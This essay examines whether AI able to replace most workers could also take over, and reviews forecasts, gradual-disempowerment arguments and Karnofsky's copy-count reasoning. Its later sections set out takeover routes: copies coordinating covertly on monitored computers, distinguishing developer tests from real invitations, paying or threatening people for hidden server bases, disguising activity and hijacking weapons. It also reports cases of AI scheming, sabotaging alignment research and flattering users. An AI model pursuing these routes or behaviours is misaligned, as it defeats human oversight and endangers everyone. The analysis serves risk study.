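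Even if Erdil is right about this, AI would become able to do AI research at about the same time as other remote work, rather than clearly afterwards. Jobs that people can do from home also account for only 46% of American wages, by the estimate Erdil uses. An AI that could do all of those jobs, including AI research, still couldn't do most nursing, building or cooking, so it could start improving itself before it reached displacement capability. Erdil expects a shortage of chips and data to prevent a sudden leap. He puts the chance of a tenfold acceleration in algorithms on a nearly fixed stock of chips within the next decade at about 10%.

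Erdil has another reason to think widespread use must come first. AI companies trained their models on the enormous amount of text that people had put on the internet over about 30 years, but no comparable record exists for many skills that people use at work. Erdil told Patel that the most efficient way to collect one would be to put AI into many workplaces and learn from the results, much as ChatGPT now asks users which of two answers they prefer. If so, AI would have to spread through the economy to become more capable. He grants that a much smaller build-out might be enough, but doubts that anyone would choose it when broad use is more efficient.

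AI companies may nevertheless choose to automate their own research first. Their researchers earn very high salaries, so even an expensive AI could be worth using in their place. The companies understand the work, hold detailed records of it and need no regulator's permission to change it. Failures also matter less in research, where one good idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, than in surgery, where almost every operation has to go right. Erdil and Barnett thought AI companies would make more money by automating ordinary office tasks, but the tools that AI companies sell to other firms' programmers have turned out to speed up their own research too.

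Events since 2025 have partly supported this prediction. AI companies have sold their systems widely for everyday work, as Erdil and Barnett expected. But by December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, while the large waves of job loss predicted to come first had not arrived. AI had also solved several famous open problems in mathematics. In 2025 Erdil had said that he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept of even slight interest to a mathematician. He and Besiroglu clearly underestimated how soon AI would do original work, although solving a problem is not the same as inventing a concept. Their literal claim, that mass displacement will come before the *full* automation of research, could still prove right, because people continue to direct the research.

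### Whether automation would give political warning

Erdil and Barnett expect people to see AI displace workers on a large scale several times before it transforms the world, so they think it is wrong to assume that public opinion about AI will stay roughly as it is until then. The transformation they have in mind is explosive growth and medical progress rather than a takeover, but the same reasoning applies to a takeover if seizing power requires a much stronger AI than displacing workers does. By the time such an AI existed, voters would be alarmed, governments would be regulating AI, and banks, power companies and armies would be using AI systems not much weaker than the one that threatened them.

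Barnett had made the political part of this argument in 2023, in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. He criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", the idea that society will ignore the danger until it is too late. That year President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, and leading scientists signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. Barnett expected rules to become stricter as AI improved, and thought governments would act against the most obvious dangers, including an AI coup. He gave a 60–90% chance that by 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

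His examples support the claim that people pay attention to AI, but they weaken the link between that attention and job losses. Impressive chatbots caused the alarm of 2023, when hardly anyone had lost work to them. Governments might therefore become alarmed even if AI were on course to be capable of takeover before it could replace human labour across the economy. People who lose their jobs, meanwhile, may demand benefits, taxes on AI companies or a ban on automation in their own trade, none of which would reveal whether a laboratory's newest model was deceiving its developers.

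Governments can also respond badly, or change their minds. Barnett worried more about poor regulation than about a lack of it. He cited a 1998 US copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks, even without infringing copyright. Some critics say the law discouraged research on encryption. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, little more than a year after it was issued. The order was one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence, though his forecast still has years to run.

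The value of a warning also depends on how long it lasts. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who studied the speed of AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, assumes that AI improves continuously as developers use more computing power and better algorithms, without the sudden jump Yudkowsky describes. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that he estimated it would take only about three years for AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He estimated that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. By comparison, the European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law.

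Cotra makes a similar point in Planned Obsolescence, which measures takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology has barely improved, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions almost at once. On the slow view, AI cannot improve itself that fast until machines also do the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on. People would see signs of this physical automation before AI could do all of a scientist's thinking. Even then, she writes, only a few years would separate automated science from a world that nobody today would recognise.

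Erdil expects a much longer warning. In April 2025 his median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He based these figures on when the AI industry's revenue might reach about $20 trillion a year, his estimate of what remote workers worldwide earn. The chipmaker Nvidia would reach that level in seven or eight years if its recent growth continued, but he expected it to slow, as the growth of internet companies did after 2000. On this timetable governments would have many chances to learn from their mistakes.

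Growth statistics might give little of that warning. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil's median date for American growth above 5% a year was between 2055 and 2060, at least a decade after his median date for the automation of remote work. He gave the two estimates on separate occasions, so the exact gap means little. But if it is even roughly right, AI could be doing all remote work for years before growth passed 5%, and people would have to look to the labour market for warning instead.

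The warning would be useful only while people still had the power to act on it. When Patel asked what would happen once AI systems drove most of the economy, Erdil agreed that they could probably take over if they somehow coordinated. He doubts they would want to, or would gain much, because they would already receive most of the income under the existing rules. On his account, the time to prepare is after AI has visibly begun to replace workers but before it runs most of the economy.

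## The view that people can lose control without any takeover-capable AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that markets, governments and cultures serve human interests reasonably well partly because they cannot run without people. If AI did the work instead, these institutions could drift away from those interests even if no AI had tried to seize power or could have succeeded. People might then lose control whichever of the two capabilities came first.

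### How institutions stop needing people

People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence them implicitly, because an institution that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them alive, trained and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

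In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of national output and consumer spending about 70%. People earn money by producing things, and their spending decides what the economy will produce next. If AI did the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that kept people in charge of investment and purchasing might also lose to faster rivals, so those decisions would pass to AI too. People who expected AI to take over an occupation would stop training for it, which would make them easier to replace.

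Governments depend on people for taxes and for staff. Even a dictatorship needs police officers, who can refuse an order. AI could generate the revenue and do the policing, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a revolt before it began. Political scientists know of something similar in "rentier states", which live on oil money and so need their citizens less. *Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of rentier states and asserts that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments share some of the oil money but tolerate little opposition. These two countries are better evidence that people can lose their say in government than that they will lose their income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its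 citizens have kept both their say and their income.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI can now produce ideas and pass them on, so a harmful ideology might spread even if its human followers did badly. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed an emotionally volatile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

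A healthy institution may not be able to rescue a failing one. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can go on buying things, but they will depend on a government that no longer depends on them. This moves the problem from the economy to the state. The companies can also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades.

How bad this would be depends on how far it went. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people might grow richer while deciding less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that either would be permanent only if people also had no realistic way to regain their influence, and that dependence on AI does not necessarily prevent them from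 regaining it. Most people already depend on power grids they don't understand, but they can still vote out the government that regulates those grids.

### Slow damage that ends in collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a related distinction. A *decisive* risk is the risk of an abrupt catastrophe, usually one that a superintelligent AI causes. An *accumulative* risk builds up through many smaller harms, which weaken society until an event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover.

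Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and criminals can break into ordinary household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments struggling with crises at home fail to respond together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The scenario involves no superintelligence, and the AI systems that cause the damage have no common plan.

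The scenario ends in breakdown, whereas the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe might keep working very efficiently but no longer serve people. Nobody gains control in the breakdown, including the AI, so the AI doesn't need to be capable of takeover. It is less clear that the collapse would be permanent. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a crisis could reach every country, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. Most economies recovered from COVID-19 within a few years.

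### How capable the AI has to be

Kulveit and colleagues assume no sudden jump in AI's abilities and no coordinated attempt to gain power, but they do assume that machines become more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions", including decision-making and even companionship. Machines that competitive would have at least displacement capability. Employers and governments must also use them for people to lose control in this way, so the loss of control can happen no faster than realized displacement.

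Some versions of this view assume even more automation. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely beginning in the 2030s. In his account, AI first automates enough industries to sustain an economy without people. A misaligned AI could then also kill everyone suddenly without cutting off its own power supply.

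The process could begin long before that, though Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds as an open research question. Cultural influence may not require any job losses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less faithfully, AI far too weak to take over could cause important work to drift away from those values while everyone involved still has a job.

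Economic influence would probably last longer. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of the transition and collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Workers might therefore gain bargaining power for years before losing it. Past automation has moved too slowly to show much about where the turning point lies. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) cites a fall of about five percentage points in labour's share of corporate income worldwide between 1975 and 2012, or 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. At that pace, a share of 60% would take 150 to 300 years to halve. AI could be much faster, but the decline so far has not brought any government or industry close to doing without workers.

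People could lose political influence at a lower level of automation, since soldiers and police officers are a small part of the workforce. A government that replaced them with AI would no longer need their consent, even if most civilians kept their jobs. But an AI that staffed the army would control its weapons, so if it were misaligned, it would already have much of what it needed for a takeover. If it were loyal, the people who commanded it would still be in charge.

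People can start losing influence well before AI is capable of a takeover, but the process probably can't finish before then. By the end, AI would be running nearly everything, so the preemption argument applies, and the slow process would finish only if the AI didn't try to take over. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz divides the problem along these lines in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. In "Phase 1", people must solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, or they lose. If they succeed, they reach "Phase 2", where they must find a stable place beside AI that is more capable and competitive than they are. Mowshowitz adds that "gradual" may mean only a few years.

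People might lose control even if they can switch the AI off. In *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, GideonF (2025) attributes this danger to competition and influence-seeking within society. For example, a company may keep running an AI that it could shut down because it would otherwise quickly lose its customers to rivals.

### Whether everybody would lose power

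Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence in this way, but doubts that everyone would. Even when nobody earns a wage, some people will own the companies and the chips, and the income from AI's work will go to them. They could have AI invest it, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned for themselves. Davidson thinks this would lead to extreme concentration of power. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the AI companies, would lose their influence too if they had truthful AI to warn them. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and they would badly want one. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

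Jan Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so owners too would be relying on the state just as it needed people less. He also doubts that those with formal power would keep real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though the King no longer has any real say in setting or spending them. An AI that worked for a government might similarly serve the institution and leave its nominal head with no role except signing documents.

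Another participant in the discussion pointed out that kings lost their power by force rather than gradually. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, James II was deposed, and the French executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. This account is more accurate and makes the comparison look more like a violent takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the rest. Kulveit is still right that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it. Kulveit and colleagues also mention the English landowners who lost influence to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. But their influence passed to other people, as Davidson predicts.

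A defender of the paper tried to show with a simple model how competition could leave even the winners without control. Two groups each have their own AI. Group A tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, while group B gives the same instruction but adds that its human members must stay in charge. The defender expects A to win, and the people in A to have lost control by then. A critic answered that if alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power just as hard and let B's members decide afterwards how to use that power.

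If alignment isn't solved, B has to spend time on safety. The critic supposed that B starts anywhere between three months behind A and three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and that it spends one month on safety. B then wins only if it started more than a month ahead, a one-in-three chance. If a month's work has an even chance of producing aligned AI, B has a one-in-six chance of both winning and keeping control, compared with a one-in-two chance of winning without the delay. That is a large drop, but the critic expects only one such delay. If every new generation of AI required another month, B would almost certainly lose in the end. Much of the disagreement is about whether staying in control requires a single delay or repeated ones, and nobody has measured the delay needed for AI much more capable than today's.

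### Whether mild misalignment would last

Davidson sees mildly misaligned AI as the distinctive case of gradual disempowerment. Such an AI does not seek power, but it might flatter its users and play down long-term dangers they would rather not hear about.

He suspects that mild misalignment is unstable, because people would set the same AI to work on alignment. Millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person, would have years to solve the problem while the slow process unfolded. If they tried honestly, each generation would be better aligned than the last and would do better alignment research. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be ordinary power-seeking AI.

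Davidson sees some ways this argument could fail. An AI might not sabotage the research but also not care whether it succeeded, and do well only at the parts people can check. Companies might also know how to build truthful AI but not sell it, because customers preferred flattery. When he wrote out the strongest case he could for gradual disempowerment, he found it more convincing than he had expected, but he still worried more about misaligned AI and human power grabs. His argument also depends on when superintelligent researchers arrive. AI that could do most office work but was no better than people at research would correct its own flaws much more slowly, and institutions could hand over a great deal to it in the meantime.

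Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, considers the paper's scenario unlikely as long as three conditions hold:

- Developers can prevent their AI from telling serious lies or tampering with measurements.
- No powerful society gives AIs strong rights, above all to property, before it is confident that they are aligned.
- No conflict reaches the point where a war that might destroy humanity looks like a good idea to somebody.

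Under these conditions, owners and politicians could see what their AI was doing and change it. Roger is unsure whether the first condition holds. He thinks AI able to replace humans could plausibly scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers, and puts the probability at perhaps 20%. He adds perhaps 10% for serious lying or tampering without scheming. But a scheming AI might also attempt a sudden takeover, so scheming is not specifically a reason to expect the slow route.

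One of the paper's authors replied that people could lose most of their influence even if all three conditions more or less held. A company can do great harm without lying, and AI can control property in practice while people own it on paper. Many shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing. Roger agreed, but observed that companies still mostly work for their shareholders' benefit. He asked for a concrete story in which the shareholders, the politicians and everyone else end up poor and powerless. Kulveit and colleagues describe the incentives in detail but give no such story, which is the weakest part of their case.

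Another commenter in that discussion was much more worried, and put the chance of something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy at about 40%. The commenter put the chance of direct takeover by a scheming AI at about 10%, after allowing for precautions. These are personal guesses, and the 40% includes outcomes in which a few people rule everyone else. Davidson also takes those outcomes seriously, so the gap between their views is smaller than it looks from the numbers.

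### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh's scenario and *Gradual Disempowerment* both leave out organised opposition, and he points to past revolts against new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and China's Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. Fear of powerful AI might cause an upheaval before such AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

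Kulveit and colleagues partly answer the point about countries. Countries that hold back may fall behind, until the strongest economies are the ones where people have the least say. The machine-breakers also lost, and Jedlička grants that the direct effect of their revolts was often short-lived. Still, a ten-year delay would matter a great deal. If protests kept people in their jobs while laboratories went on improving AI, takeover capability would be more likely to arrive before the slow loss of control was complete. Resistance would make both catastrophes less likely only if it also slowed the development of AI, which Jedlička considers possible.

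### Slow loss followed by sudden takeover

The slow and sudden routes can also combine. The author who replied to Roger was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because it makes a takeover more likely, and admitted that the paper contains little about this. Christiano described something similar in 2019, in a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote. He expected machine learning to optimise for whatever people can measure, which could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". He also thought that patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence could spread through the system and eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

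Whether an AI can take over depends on the defences against it, so a slow loss of human influence could make takeover possible for an AI that was no more capable than before. Suppose an AI can disable a country's power grid for a week. Today engineers would restore the power by hand, and the government would look for whoever was responsible. After twenty years of automation, few engineers might remember how to run the grid, and officials might ask another copy of the same AI what had gone wrong. The same attack could then succeed. In this case AI would be able to replace most workers first, and would later be able to take over *because* it had replaced them.

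The same twenty years could also strengthen defences, because defenders would have better AI too and a public that had lost its jobs might be far more suspicious of AI. The outcome would depend on whether the defenders' AI was loyal and whether people could still act without it. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolution interrupted them, and does not rule out AI takeover attempts. A revolution could give AI the opportunity to take over if a frightened government put it in command of the police and army to suppress the uprising.

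## Does the ability to replace most workers imply the ability to take over?

The preemption argument rests on an inference from displacement capability to takeover capability, which has four steps:

1. AI that can replace most workers can also replace researchers, security engineers, military planners and army officers.
2. It can run in a very large number of copies.
3. The copies can act together for a shared goal.
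4. Together they outmatch the people and the other AI systems defending against them.

The argument works only if all four steps hold. Someone who gave each step an 80% chance, assuming the previous ones held, would be only 41% confident in the conclusion.

### Karnofsky's copy count

The best-known argument that AI able to replace most workers could also take over is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Bostrom and others had imagined a takeover by AI far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than people could also take over, by outnumbering them. He compares these AIs to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

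He starts with one AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely. Developing such a system takes far more computation than running it, so once training is over, the same chips can run a great many copies. He bases his estimates of both costs on Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need:

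- Training takes 10^30 operations.
- Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
- Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of work.
- A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this comes to roughly 300 million years of work.

If training took a year, the same chips could then run about 300 million copies for another year. That is over 1,000 times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. Karnofsky treats this number as a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip.

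The arithmetic is right, but the answer is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure would cut the population to about 30 million. The initial population would also be smaller if AI took less computation to train. If the first human-level AI needed only 10^28 operations, its developers would have enough chips for about three million copies. Alexander, on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), credits Cotra's report with predicting the AI boom but says that its headline date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. If human-level AI arrives decades earlier than that, it will probably have needed less training computation than the report's central estimate, so there will be fewer copies at first.

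More recent estimates start from what AI companies run. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's systems produced about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. If a person thinks the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, as the paper estimates, that output would match that of 80 million people. But on a set of software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 model used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what took a person an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's output would match that of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI arrived at 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The 7 million figure covers only tasks that AI could already do. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate for the human brain gives a much lower figure, about 100,000.

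These numbers also provide a check on Karnofsky's inputs. GPT-5 needed roughly 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so keeping pace with a human programmer would have taken between 3 × 10^12 and 2 × 10^14 operations per second. Karnofsky's 10^14 is near the top of that range, so he may have overestimated the computing power needed to run a copy. His estimate for training, 10^30 operations, is much further from current practice. The chips that OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 performed about 10^25 operations a day and would have needed about 270 years to reach that total. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, spending on computing is growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. At those rates, the companies could close the gap in four or five years.

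Since 2022, AI models have also begun to get better answers by computing for longer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that the first human-level systems will have less impact if developers rely heavily on this extra computation when customers use a model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, likewise predicts that fewer copies will run at once. If each copy needed 100 times as much computation, Karnofsky's figure of 300 million copies would fall to three million.

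The shortage might not last long. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If that continued, the budget that runs three million copies would run about 40 million after a year and 500 million after two. The 13-fold estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and costs may fall more slowly for ordinary jobs.

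None of this casts much doubt on the number of copies once AI has displacement capability, because AI that could replace most of the world's workers would have to do the work of at least a billion and a half people. The number of copies matters more at an earlier stage. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt, who studies how to control misaligned AI, interprets Anthropic's "powerful AI" as AI that would run in millions of copies, each far faster than a person, and could automate almost any remote job, though there might not be enough chips to automate all of them at once. He tentatively suggests that it could do more than a quarter of the white-collar work that Americans can do remotely. If ordinary professional skills are enough for a takeover, AI like this would have them well before it could replace most workers.

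### Which jobs AI can do

Researchers, security engineers and military planners are a tiny fraction of the world's workers. AI could replace most workers by learning to drive, clean, sell, harvest and keep accounts, and still be useless at planning a war. Different AI systems might also do different jobs, since a company that makes robot harvesters has no reason to teach them about computer security.

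In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine Asterisk, Lee expects automation to rely heavily on specialised machines. A robot bolted to the factory floor might do 95% to 99% of a job, with a person beside it to do the rest. Cotra expects robots to become more general. She points out that AI learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time, because its developers trained it on a very broad range of material. If AI learns physical work in the same way, a system that can do most jobs will probably also have many of the skills needed for a takeover. If Lee is right, the number of jobs AI can do is much weaker evidence about those skills.

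Even a very general AI might be only an average worker, and a large number of average workers may not match a brilliant strategist. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. They had expert advice and gave him a very hard game, so numbers and organisation did help. Karnofsky largely avoids this problem by assuming that his AIs can do whatever remote workers can, including scientists, software engineers and financial traders. This is almost complete automation of desk work, a much stronger assumption than that AI can replace most workers.

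AI's progress has been uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, also by Greenblatt, describes experiments from early 2026 in which AI agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects. The agents could test their own programs, so they could see the results of poor decisions and try again. On research projects, where success was harder to check, their main weakness was bad judgement. Greenblatt thought AI's judgement was improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks.

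A takeover has more in common with the research projects than with the programming. The AI could rehearse parts of it, such as breaking into a copy of the software, but it couldn't rehearse how a government would react, and a failed attempt would put people on guard. Most jobs are messy too, though, so poor judgement also holds back the replacement of workers. An AI that had learned to handle difficult customers, unreliable suppliers and unexpected breakdowns would be more worrying than one that had replaced the same number of people at clean tasks. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the nature of this gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AI.

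### Whether the copies could act together

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that developers, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that cooperate against people, and then considers who would win. He doesn't argue that the copies would cooperate in this way, which is reasonable because his purpose was to separate AI's capabilities from its motives. The definition of takeover capability also sets motives aside, but if the AIs were unable to organise a rebellion, that would still count against their having the capability.

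AI that could replace the staff of a large company would already be able to divide up a project, pass on information and settle disagreements. Doing this in secret is harder, because copies of the AI would have to find one another on monitored computers and tell whether an invitation to rebel came from an ally or was a developer's test. Karnofsky says only that they would have many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other.

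Copies of the same model have an advantage over human conspirators, who have to persuade people with different interests to trust them. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a handful of companies might each run a million copies of one to three top models, so that about ten minds would in effect decide almost everything.

But identical copies do not necessarily want the same outcome. If each wants a high score on its own task, they are rivals whenever one can gain at another's expense, just as identical twins may both want the whole inheritance. They share a goal only if they want a particular state of the world, regardless of which copy brings it about. Models from different companies would also have had different training. Karnofsky expects a balance of power between companies to be little help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together.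 It is far from certain that they would be willing, because an AI that wanted land or computing power might get better terms from a government, which already has both, than from a rival AI.

The answer therefore depends on which systems count as "the AIs". All the AI in the world acting together could probably take over earlier than any one company's model on its own. But the danger comes from the systems that might actually cooperate in a takeover, and the fewer of them there are, the more AI is left to defend against them.

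### Whether they could beat the defenders

A large population isn't enough to let a country conquer the world. India has more workers than Karnofsky's 300 million AIs, as well as an army, nuclear weapons and a lot of land, and it couldn't do it. But Karnofsky's AIs could multiply much faster than a country's population, and far more of them could work at the level of well-paid experts. He also expects that, by default, people would already have put them to work throughout the economy, perhaps operating robots and weapons, so they would be attacking many institutions from the inside.

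The AIs' most obvious weakness is that people can switch off the computers they run on. Karnofsky agrees that if the threat became obvious, people could attack or shut down the few areas with most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need a safe "headquarters". They might pay or threaten people into renting property for them, or disguise their activity so that a company thought its servers were doing ordinary work. If they already operated enough military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. They could then build up enough weapons to deter an attack, as some small countries have.

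Karnofsky calls these examples speculative, and most of them give people some chance to intervene. Allies can change their minds, banks can freeze accounts and governments can cut off electricity. However intelligent an AI was, inventing a new weapon would still require some building and testing. A new fighter aircraft commonly takes over a decade to go from design to large-scale production. Hijacking existing weapons would be much quicker, but only if they were already under computer control. The chance of success would therefore depend on how far armies and factories had adopted AI, as well as on how capable the AI was.

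Slow adoption may carry its own dangers, however. Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. Much of the world's computing power would then be available to any AI that escaped, which the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The AI could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people and earn money to rent more servers. Karnofsky thinks this could in many ways be more dangerous than a world full of AI, because the escaped system would have little competition for servers. However, it would start without other AIs already working inside banks and armies, and people would still know how to run the institutions it faced.

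The defenders' most important resource might be their own AI. According to Cold Takes, what matters is how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans, but this is true only if all the AIs are on the same side. Suppose that five companies each run 300 million equally capable copies. If one company's model rebels and the others stay loyal, the loyal copies alone outnumber the rebels four to one. If three companies' models rebel, they outnumber the loyal ones by 900 million to 600 million. The defenders might also not know which models to trust. Shutting down all five would stop the rebels running on company servers, but it would also deprive the defenders of their best help and halt any services that depended on AI.

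### Half of all work compared with all of it

The ability to replace workers is much stronger evidence of the ability to take over if AI can do all paid work than if it can do half. Generals, spies, hackers and weapons designers are all paid, so AI that could do every job could do theirs. It could also run any kind of organisation that people can. People would have no skill that the AI lacked, and their best defences would be loyal AI and control of the machines.

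Whether the ability to do half of all work implies the ability to take over depends on which work AI can do, as with Kokotajlo's 30% of tasks. If AI could do almost all desk work but hardly any manual work, it would have most of the skills on Bostrom's list. The inference would then be fairly strong, even though billions of people would still have jobs that AI couldn't do.

AI that can do 99% of the work may still be unable to take over if it depends on people for the last 1%. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile that needs somebody on site for the few tasks its robots can't do. There are similar tasks all over the world, and the people who do them could refuse. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. If that fell to thousands or hundreds, she thinks a small group of defectors or coerced workers could become important to a takeover. Workers might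 therefore be able to block a takeover together until automation was almost complete, and then lose that ability quickly.

An AI that could replace every human worker would be in a very strong position, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to take over. Employers might not have bought the robots yet, and the army might still be human. The AI would then have to get control of machines that people owned and guarded.

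The preemption argument is therefore much weaker for the early part of gradual disempowerment than for the end. The early part would be short on Davidson's timetable but could last decades on Erdil's.

### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra distinguishes stages of automation more finely. In Planned Obsolescence in 2026, she applied her three grades (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to AI research and AI production (from chip factories to power plants), the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others.

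| Grade | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI can make at least some progress with no people | AI and robots can produce at least some AI with no people |
| Parity | Losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people | Losing the AI would slow production more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people | Production would go faster without people |

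Cotra expected AI to become adequate at research within a couple of years, and wouldn't have been shocked to learn that it already was. She thought parity could take another couple of years. AI companies would then in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and supremacy in research could follow within a year. The resulting systems would probably need far less data to learn new skills, such as controlling robots or making chips. Automating production would then mainly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

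Redwood Research gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in research and mid-2032 for parity in production. The two years or so between them probably overstate the gap she would expect, because each milestone has a small chance of taking a very long time, and these chances accumulate and push the later medians back. For example, Greenblatt's medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top human experts are about three and a half years apart, but he expects a typical gap of only about 1.75 years if research parity arrives before 2035.

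Cotra considers takeover trivial at the last milestone, supremacy in production, mainly because making AI draws on so many physical and scientific skills. She reasons that a system that does this work better without people would also do better without them at almost any physical task with a measurable result. Her examples include mining ore, launching something into space and blowing something up.

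If she is right, AI will be able to take over by the time it reaches supremacy in production, at least if AI systems act together. A single misaligned model could still face loyal ones that were just as capable. An earlier stage might be enough. Greenblatt forecasts a milestone that combines parity in production with parity in winning wars, including strategy, tactics and logistics, with a median of late 2034. He defines parity as the point at which firing all the people would do less harm than going back to the AI of 2020. If all the world's AI turned against people after reaching this milestone, and kept control of the machines it operated, people would be left with roughly the AI of 2020 and the AI would probably win.

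The milestones roughly indicate the earliest date at which an AI could take over by killing everybody, because it would then have to be self-sufficient, which requires at least adequacy in production. They don't give an earliest date for takeover in general, because an AI might take over without producing AI, such as by hacking or manipulating a government.

The milestones also differ from displacement capability, since producing AI doesn't involve nursing, teaching or cutting hair. AI that could run mines and chip factories without people could probably learn most such jobs, but patients might still prefer a human nurse. AI could therefore reach the last milestone before it can replace every worker, even if it can already replace most of them.

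### Whether the inference works in reverse

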